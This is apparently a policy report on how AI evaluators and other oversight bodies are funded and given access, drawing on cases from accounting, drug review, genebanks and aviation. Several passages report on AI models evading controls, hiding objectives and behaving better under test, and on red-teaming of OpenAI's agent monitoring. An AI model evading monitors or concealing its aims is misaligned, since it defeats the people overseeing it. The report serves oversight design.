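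The fee also gives the PCAOB little independence from government, because the SEC must approve it every year. In January 2026 the SEC approved a fee of $306 million, 18.4% less than the year before (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). The board expected to lose 47 of its 864 posts during the year (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended this kind of budget control as a check on a powerful body, since the fee "functions as a tax" (quoted in King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026). His argument is reasonable, because a body that could set its own compulsory fee would have little reason to control its costs. But a hostile SEC could use the same power to weaken inspections without changing any rule.

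Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm pays for the review, even when the regulator appoints the expert. This arrangement needs no central fund, and the regulator can match the expert to the problem. It works less well for routine checks because the regulator usually has to suspect a problem first. If the firm appoints the expert, an expert who hopes for more work from it may be lenient, even though the regulator can reject the firm's choice.

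The Health Effects Institute, an American research body founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor manufacturers fund it jointly. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had a new team reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which strengthened the case for rules that much of industry opposed. Having two funders with opposing interests can protect a body from either of them, but the institute's funders contribute voluntarily and either could withdraw.

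### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. At present, developers mostly choose their own evaluators. Even California's law on IVOs, passed in September 2026, does not require developers to use one.

Under the proposal, the law would require developers to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their systems require. The money would go to a fund administrator within the body that designates IVOs. The administrator would have its own governance, and neither developers nor IVOs could take part in it. A publicly accountable authority would approve the budget and fees, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

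The administrator would also assign the evaluators, with oversight from a committee whose members serve fixed terms. IVOs would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would check their competence and security first and compare prices only among those that passed. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not propose a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

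Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting systems and responding to incidents. Neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluator could block this work. The reserve would do a similar job to Gujarat's repeat checks, where auditors knew that any reading had a one-in-five chance of a second measurement. But Kalkar and colleagues propose releasing the reserve when documented risks or doubts about the evidence justify it, so a lenient evaluation that raised no suspicion might never be rechecked. Setting aside some of the reserve for random checks would close this gap.

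Competitive bids would probably find better-qualified evaluators than a lottery, but they give the administrator more discretion. An administrator who wanted to avoid trouble with developers could keep choosing lenient evaluators and justify the choices on technical grounds. A lottery among qualified bidders would limit that discretion. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could benefit from a compulsory fund.

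### Do user fees create dependence?

A compulsory fee stops a single company from punishing its inspector by taking its money elsewhere, but the inspector may still come to depend on the industry as a whole. American drug review is the longest-running test of this. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their new medicines. A full application now costs more than $4 million, and fees provide roughly two-thirds of the budget for human drug review. Congress must renew the system every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry before each renewal.

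The industry wanted faster decisions, so the FDA accepted deadlines in return for the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to later leave the market or receive serious safety warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected its analysis but stood by the main finding. Until 2002 the FDA also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the fees funded the work companies most wanted while safety monitoring had to compete for other funds.

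Defenders of the fees reply that the FDA gets its money whether it approves or rejects a drug, and that a company cannot take its application to a competing US regulator. The credit agencies had neither protection. Patients also gain from faster reviews. A 2005 study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that approvals had become much quicker without a significant rise in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. However, withdrawals are rare, so such a study could miss a modest increase in harm.

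The evidence suggests that the danger comes less from the fees than from what the industry can negotiate in exchange for them. AI developers release models every few months and would push for short deadlines, so evaluators could face the same pressure as FDA reviewers unless someone other than the developers decided how long an evaluation takes. A fixed share of the fees should also pay for monitoring after a model's release.

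### Neutral money for standards

Nguyen and colleagues would limit industry money more strictly, paying for safety specifications only with neutral, non-industry funds. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, for example through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs common benchmarks for AI. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. The think tank RAND would cover national security, and groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology would cover civil rights.

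Accounting gives some reason to keep industry donations away from people who write standards. In early 2001, the foundation behind the new international accounting board was raising money from large companies, including Enron. An email later made public shows that Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether a contribution would bring access to the standard-setting process.

The proposal is weaker on where neutral money would come from. Government funding would make the standards depend on politicians, and charitable money in AI is not always neutral. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, so a strict rule would exclude two of the largest potential sources. Shared tools also give companies some influence, since the people who build a test affect what it can detect.

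The two proposals differ on whether industry money is safe to use if companies are required to pay it. Kalkar and colleagues would accept it once companies have no say over how it is spent, while Nguyen and colleagues would still keep it away from the people who write specifications. Before 2002, the US accounting standards board relied partly on contributions from companies and accounting firms. Since the Enron scandal, listed companies have had to fund it through a fee like the PCAOB's. They still lobby hard against standards they dislike, but they can no longer threaten to stop contributing.

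## Funding that survives the loss of a funder

Any source of funding for an oversight body can end, and sources differ in what ends them and how much warning the body gets. No company can end a compulsory fee by refusing to pay it, but the legislature that created the fee can repeal it.

| Source of income | What stops the money | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Heavy investment losses, or years of overspending | Over years or decades |
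| Levy | Repeal, a court ruling, a cut by whoever approves the rate, or the failure of a large payer | Usually within a year |
| Yearly government budget | Legislators leave the body out of one budget | Within a year |
| Sale of standards and services | Customers find a rival, or get the standards free | Over months or years |
| Renewable gifts | The funder changes its priorities or runs out of money | When the current grant ends |

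### What an endowment costs

Of these sources, only an endowment can keep paying after everyone who contributed to it has gone. To last indefinitely, it can spend no more than its real return, which is what its investments earn after inflation and fees. The capital it needs is therefore

capital = yearly spending / real return

Oversight with no end date needs an endowment that preserves its capital, unlike a reactor's decommissioning fund, which can run down to zero because the job ends. An oversight body that spends $50 million a year needs an endowment of $1.67 billion if the real return is 3% ($50 million / 0.03) and $1.25 billion if it is 4%. That one-point difference changes the endowment required by more than $400 million, and nobody knows what markets will return over the next 50 years.

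The formula also assumes the same return every year. Suppose a fund of $1.25 billion expects 4% but loses 20% in its first year. After paying out $50 million at the end of that year, it has $950 million, which earns only $38 million a year at 4%. The trustees can cut the budget by about a quarter, or keep spending $50 million and run out of money about 36 years later. A fund that planned for a 3% return would have started with $1.67 billion and would still have $1.28 billion after the same bad year, enough to earn the full $50 million at 4%.

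Large swings in returns slow a fund's growth even when the average return stays the same. A fund that gains 24% one year and loses 16% the next has an average annual return of 4%, but it grows by only about 4% over the two years. If it spent 4% every year, it would shrink. Trustees with volatile investments have to spend less or raise more capital.

### The Crop Trust

Genebanks store the seeds of crop varieties for breeders to use later, for example to find resistance to a new disease. Staff have to keep the seeds cold, test them and regrow them when they weaken. The Crop Trust's *How Does the Endowment Fund Work?* points out that even a short gap in funding can cause permanent loss of material. The Crop Trust, an international organisation founded in 2004, is building an endowment to pay for this work.

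To limit the effect of market volatility on Crop Trust's spending, the board's policy is to withdraw at most 4% a year of the fund's average value over the previous 12 quarters. According to Crop Trust's *2025 Financial Statements*, the board allowed up to 3.7% in 2025 and drew 3.31%. Investment returns nearly doubled, from 7.3% in 2024 to 14.3% in 2025, as Crop Trust's *Finance and investment* reports, but spending from the endowment rose by less than 10%, to $10 million. The rule would also spread the effect of a crash over three years, but a lasting loss would still reduce the budget.

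Raising the capital has been much harder than managing it. The Crop Trust's *Future funding of CGIAR genebanks* (2018) estimated that international genebanks would need an endowment of about $500 million, enough for $20 million a year, and that important national collections would need another $250 million. In its financing strategy for 2030, the Crop Trust set a target of $850 million, enough for $34 million a year, and calculated that at the existing pace it would not reach that until 2050. The fund held $398 million at the end of 2025. The earliest estimates of genebank running costs were also too low. *Funding genebank routines forever*, from CGIAR, the network of crop research centres that runs many of the main genebanks, explains that they were based on what underfunded genebanks were spending, which was less than proper maintenance costs. Anyone who priced an AI oversight body from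 the budgets of today's small evaluators could make the same mistake.

New gifts to the Crop Trust's endowment fell from $37.7 million in 2024 to $57,000 in 2025, but its long-term grants continued. An organisation that depended on those gifts would have been in serious trouble. Germany and the United States have provided more than half of the $302 million that the Crop Trust (2026) lists as received by June 2026. If both stopped giving, the fund would grow more slowly, but neither could take back what it had already paid in.

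One of the genebanks the endowment supports belongs to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, a research organisation that depends mostly on current income. It spent $188 million in 2025 against revenue of $177 million, and its reserves covered about 86 days of spending, according to the Alliance's *Finances*. If a funder leaves, reserves of that size only give managers time to cut costs or find another.

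The Crop Trust has also tried borrowing money to invest. In 2017 Germany's development bank lent it €50 million at a low interest rate. By the end of 2025 it still owed €33 million and held investments worth €38.6 million, so it could repay the loan and add the difference to the endowment. A fall in the markets could instead have left it owing more than the investments were worth.

The endowment also contributes to the running costs of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicates of other genebanks' seeds in the Norwegian Arctic. By the end of 2025, the vault held 1,378,238 samples from 131 genebanks, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. After the Syrian war cut an international research centre off from its collection near Aleppo, the centre withdrew duplicates from Svalbard to rebuild the collection.

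Norway owns the vault, and NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank, operates it. If the Crop Trust failed, Norway could keep the vault open while it looked for another partner. But the three parties' agreement runs for ten years from July 2017, so they will have to renew or replace it in 2027. Funding for new deposits is less secure than funding for storage, because many poorer genebanks can send seeds only when a temporary project pays for growing, packing and shipping them.

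### Wellcome and the risk of one company's shares

An endowment can still depend on a single company through its investments. When the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left his whole company to a charitable trust for medical research. For the next 50 years the trust's income came mainly from that company's dividends, so a failed drug or a bad year could reduce the money for research.

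The trustees of the Wellcome Trust sold about a quarter of the drug company Wellcome on the stock market in 1986. A second sale in 1992 raised more than £2 billion and cut their stake to about 40%, and in 1995 they sold the rest to a competitor, Glaxo. They invested the proceeds widely, and those investments are now worth more than £35 billion. The company disappeared in the merger with Glaxo, but the trust is still one of the world's largest funders of medical research. The trustees could diversify because they had the power to sell. A charity whose founder forbids its trustees to sell his company's shares may not outlive the company.

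### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020 the Oversight Board has reviewed Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money it has already handed over. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before a contract ends. These rules give members considerable protection if they decide against Meta.

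The trust is much weaker as a source of lasting income. Kalkar and colleagues report that it received $130 million to cover six years, or about $21.7 million a year. As an endowment earning a 4% real return, $130 million would have provided only $5.2 million a year, and a permanent budget of $21.7 million a year would have required about $540 million. The trust was designed to spend its capital, so Meta has had to top it up, including with $150 million in 2022. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the Board relies wholly on Meta to continue. Meta cannot punish a particular decision by cancelling this year's budget, but members who want the Board to survive know that Meta will decide on the next payment.

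### When the largest levy payer fails

A levy needs no large sum at the start, since the industry pays each year. Its weakness is that a few companies may provide most of the money. Suppose three AI developers fund a $50 million oversight body, with company A paying 40% ($20 million), B 35% ($17.5 million) and C 25% ($12.5 million). If A fails, the body's income drops to $30 million until someone resets the rates. The reserve it needs is

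reserve = yearly budget × share lost × years until the reset

| Who fails | Income left | Reserve for a 12-month gap | Reserve for an 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| A and B | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | $56 million |

To restore the budget after A's failure, B and C would have to raise their payments by two-thirds, to about $29.2 million and $20.8 million. That would give them good reason to lobby for a smaller budget. If A's customers moved to B and C, a levy based on revenue would automatically recover part of the loss, but a fixed charge per company would not.

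The second row matters because companies in one industry often get into financial trouble at the same time. A crash in AI investment could bankrupt two developers in the same year, and the body might then have more work, since somebody would have to find out what happened to their models. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law specify beforehand how their proposed fund handles reserves and insolvency. They also suggest collecting fees in advance, which would delay the funding gap and save the body from claiming unpaid fees in a bankruptcy.

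### Selling standards and services

A standards body can also earn money by selling training, tests and copies of its standards. This makes it independent of donors and ministers, but customers can leave. Income from copies also became less secure in 2023, when a US appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards free online if they had become part of the law, because people should be able to read the rules they must obey. A body that loses sales this way may rely more on testing fees, which come from the companies it judges.

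### Yearly government budgets

A government can pay for oversight without industry money, but legislators who dislike an oversight body can then close it by cutting its funding, without abolishing it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the office, and it published about 750 reports. It cost about $22 million a year in 1995, when a new Republican majority wanted to show that it could cut Congress's own spending. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated other work. Congress gave it only enough money to close, and it shut on 29 September 1995.

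Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists on paper, without staff or money. Balanced supervision had helped its reputation but could not secure its budget. An agency can survive on yearly budgets, as the Government Accountability Office has since 1921. Government contracts carry a similar risk. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities depended on one, and its funding nearly lapsed in April 2025.

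### The US consumer finance bureau

Congress tried to avoid this danger when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement meant to insulate it from political pressure (Payment Expert, *US court blocks CFPB funding dispute*, 2026). Each quarter the director tells the Fed how much the bureau needs, up to a legal cap, and the Fed must transfer that amount. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Congress could still change the cap, and in July 2025 it reduced the cap by nearly half.

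The more serious weakness is that the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has to request its money, and the president can dismiss the director. In 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, planned to dismiss most of the staff and said he would not make the next request. Without it, the bureau would have run out of money in early 2026, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Court rules that Trump Administration must fund CFPB* (2026).

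The law says the bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", and the administration's legal argument depended on the meaning of that phrase. In a November 2025 memo described by Fortune (2025), the Justice Department interpreted it as profits. The Fed's interest costs had exceeded its earnings since 2022, so on this reading there was nothing to request. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that earnings meant gross income and ordered the bureau to ask for its money. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* quotes her calling the funding lapse "manufactured".

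On 9 January 2026 Vought requested $145 million, though he disagreed with the ruling, according to Orrick's *CFPB requests $145M from Fed after court order* (2026). The money arrived later that month. PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order* reports that the amount was just over half of what the bureau had previously needed for a quarter, and that its bank examinations had stopped. The court could require the director to request money, but he still decided how much was "reasonably necessary".

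In June 2026 an appeals court blocked a plan to immediately cut about two-thirds of the bureau's staff, after an earlier attempt to cut up to 90% (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged lawmakers to limit its funding further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). In September another federal judge found the attempt to halt the bureau's funding unlawful and unconstitutional, after two others had ruled similarly (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

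Opponents of the rulings point out that the US Constitution allows federal spending only when Congress has authorised it by law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that paying the CFPB while the Fed makes a loss creates a serious problem under that rule. Yearly votes on funding also have a democratic justification, since legislators need some way to restrain an agency that performs badly. Even so, an agency's head should not be able to close it by declining to send a letter requesting its funding.

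A law creating a new oversight body could avoid this by setting the amount with a formula and requiring payment on a fixed date without any request. It should also define the source of the money more carefully than "combined earnings". Hostile managers could still leave the money unspent, so the body would need secure appointments as well as secure income.

### Grants and AI evaluation

Independent AI evaluators often rely on grants and on free computing credits from technology companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which depended on time-limited resources. One language benchmark used five short-term sources of computing, each requiring a separate application. None of the five benchmarking projects among the 12 documented access to computing beyond the current project, although they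 would need it to test new models.

The study looked for lasting capacity, which it defined as dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. None of the 12 projects documented all three. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing. Some projects did very good work on little money. A South African team used volunteers and its university's hardware to build a benchmark with a high degree of independence, but relying on volunteers limited how much it could do.

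This is evidence that grants can pay for a good evaluation without leaving anyone in place to repeat it when the model changes. The evidence is limited because the sample is small, the researchers worked from public documents, and they had no comparison group with permanent funding. Short-term funding is still a plausible explanation, because an evaluator whose grant ends in a year has trouble keeping experienced staff and has a reason not to upset the company that provides its computing credits.

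### Endowing AI oversight with gifts

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body, funded mainly by philanthropists, to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. The paper estimates that the body would need about $50 million for its first two to three years, or $17–25 million a year. Sustaining that spending permanently would require an endowment of roughly $420–625 million, assuming a 4% real return.

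Bollinger and colleagues chose philanthropy because donors can plan further ahead than elected governments and need not have ties to the companies. But donors do not answer to the public and can change their minds faster than voters can change a government. Most AI safety funders are in the United States and Britain, and they may share assumptions about which risks matter. Bollinger and colleagues would therefore limit how much any one donor or region could contribute and add money provided jointly by several governments. A completed endowment would solve the problem of donors leaving, but it would not correct a narrow choice of purpose or trustees at the start.

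Gifts from the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders would ultimately come from AI companies' shares. Bollinger and colleagues warn that recipients can still become dependent on a company when its money passes through an intermediary foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants). This warning is convincing for grants that need renewal, but a single irrevocable gift is different because the donor has no later payment to withhold.

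An oversight body that holds shares in a developer it inspects loses money when its findings lower the share price. If its whole $1.25 billion endowment is in those shares, a finding that lowers the price by 10% costs it $125 million, or two and a half years of its budget. If it had sold the shares and bought a broad fund with 5% in that developer, the same fall would cost it about $6 million. The charter should require the body either to sell donated AI shares promptly or to accept only cash. Cash is simpler, but US tax law often makes it cheaper for donors to give shares that have risen in value. Selling a very large stake quickly, however, can push down its price.

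A permanent endowment may be the wrong use of the money if the greatest danger is close. At a 4% real return, $1.25 billion provides $50 million a year indefinitely, while spending it all over ten years would provide about $154 million a year. People who expect the next decade to be decisive have a reasonable case for spending faster. The case is weaker for tasks that will still matter afterwards, such as keeping records of dangerous models that remain in circulation.

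A levy could pay for most of the testing among these tasks, and a smaller endowment could pay for the core staff and records that the body could not easily rebuild. A core budget of $10 million a year would require an endowment of $250 million if the body withdrew 4% a year, or $333 million if it withdrew 3%. If AI companies' share prices collapsed and the levy failed with them, a diversified endowment could keep the core running while the legislature found other funding.

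## Access to the technology and the people able to test it

An oversight body with secure funding and appointments can still fail if the company it oversees decides what it may examine, when and on what terms. A testing laboratory can buy a kettle in a shop, but only the developer has a frontier model and its training records before release. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. This allows a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings to offer less access for the next release.

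Restricted access can make an honest evaluation nearly worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tried to evade its controls in 1% of its tasks during training. An evaluator who reads 300 task records chosen at random from all of training has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one attempt. But if all the attempts happened in one of ten stages, and the company gives access to only one stage without knowing where the attempts are, the chance falls to about 10%, however many records the evaluator reads. A company that knows where they are can reduce the chance to zero by giving access to a different stage.

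### What each kind of access can establish

| Access to | What an overseer can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | How the model behaves for ordinary users and how well its safeguards resist misuse | Dangers that arise before release |
| Internal model, including versions from during training | What the model can do without safeguards, and when a bad tendency appeared | How the company uses the model |
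| Records, such as logs, training data and risk analyses | Whether the company's public account matches what it knew | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Which records exist and which questions to ask | What employees are afraid to disclose |
| Running systems | Whether monitoring and shutdown procedures work when someone tries to defeat them | Failures in systems outside the test |

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks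 also depend on how a company monitors its models, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

A small experiment at Anthropic supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, as a customer would, failed. One failed team is weak evidence, but the result fits Apollo's argument.

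Tests of running systems can lead to quick repairs. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways around it and reports that one important type of training had no monitoring when the work began. OpenAI has since extended the system to cover that training for its most capable models.

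### Invitation, contract and law

An overseer can get access to the technology through a company's invitation, a contract or a legal requirement. An invitation is quick to arrange, and the company may share more when it isn't forced to, but the overseer has no right to return. A contract gives the overseer rights for a fixed period, but the company negotiates the terms and can decline to renew it.

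A legal right of access lets a regulator inspect a technology without relying on the company's goodwill. The operator of a US nuclear plant must give the regulator's resident inspectors an on-site office and immediate access to the plant. The regulator moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, appoint outside experts to examine it and fine a developer that refuses access.

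A law that grants access must also define how much access is enough. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator write down beforehand which question it will answer and what evidence it needs, and that the body that licenses evaluators check whether the request is proportionate. A company could object and offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company might get a better result by withholding records than by sharing them. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software developer for its data and could not give the state's auditor complete records.

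### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, just after Amodei made the same commitment for Anthropic. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, full editorial control, and protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and lost funding. No developer may own or govern the evaluators under these conditions. Developers may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.

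Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the terms in more detail. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company followed on 16 November with pilots for four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The table compares three of these arrangements.

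| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
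| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This lets Transluce appeal to people outside the company's management, though many of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board.

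Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most serious restriction in the agreement, because outside testing of released products is no substitute for testing those models. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain its own limitations an essential part of the deal.

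Critics soon compared the pilots with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

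The argument sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to. But it had no arbitrator who could order OpenAI to open more of its records, so for now its main remedy is to embarrass the company.

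### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, deeper access allowed METR to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question for 11 weeks and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

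METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had accelerated considerably and that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, called a higher figure plausible. Nobody outside the company could have found that difference by testing a released model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

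Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not only the narrow categories it described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The assessment states this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

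Anthropic's reason is partly commercial, but publishing a recipe for faster AI research could also make the risk worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this kind of trust. AI evaluators have no settled methods comparable to the rules accountants use to check a company's books, and other researchers can improve the methods only if they see the evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing as much as possible, but a weaker one for publishing the details that would most help a competitor. An overseer could share those confidentially with a second team.

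Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, made a similar request when he asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined because the report contains commercially sensitive material. On 4 December Byrne (2026) asked again, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee's elected members have not seen some of the evidence shown to an evaluator that Anthropic chose. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they have little practical power to punish a refusal.

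### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Legal powers of access help only if a regulator has enough people to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose the employees who did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw all of them, about 1,500 in total.

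The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but FAA engineers did not receive a complete analysis of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

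An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly, and that some Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf had faced undue pressure. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that some of the employees acting for the FAA had known of safety problems but not told the agency. The FAA had the legal right to see everything it needed, but it relied on people whose pay and promotion depended on Boeing to look for it.

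In December 2020 Congress changed the law on delegation but did not end the practice. The FAA must now approve each new manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it must review new safety-critical features itself before delegating their approval. Manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and they face penalties if their managers interfere with the work of employees acting for the FAA. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

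The FAA kept delegating because the alternative was expensive. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason. METR's staff at Anthropic, unlike Boeing's designated staff, have an outside employer that controls their careers. That advantage would disappear if an AI law let developers' own employees certify models.

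### Pay, careers and qualifications

Skilled evaluators are scarce partly because developers pay more. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, and US civil-service salaries are usually capped a little below $200,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised comparable jobs at more than $300,000, not counting any company shares.

People also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the research group that METR grew out of, became head of safety at the US government's AI institute, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves give overseers knowledge they could hardly get any other way, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it.

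Friendships can compromise an evaluator's independence, as money can. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. The last problem is the most serious, because METR could address the others by hiring more people and recusing those with close ties. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Kalkar and colleagues worry more about shared assumptions, because evaluators who think about AI risk as developers do may overlook the same dangers.

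OpenAI's rules for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A developer may also try to buy an evaluator's whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

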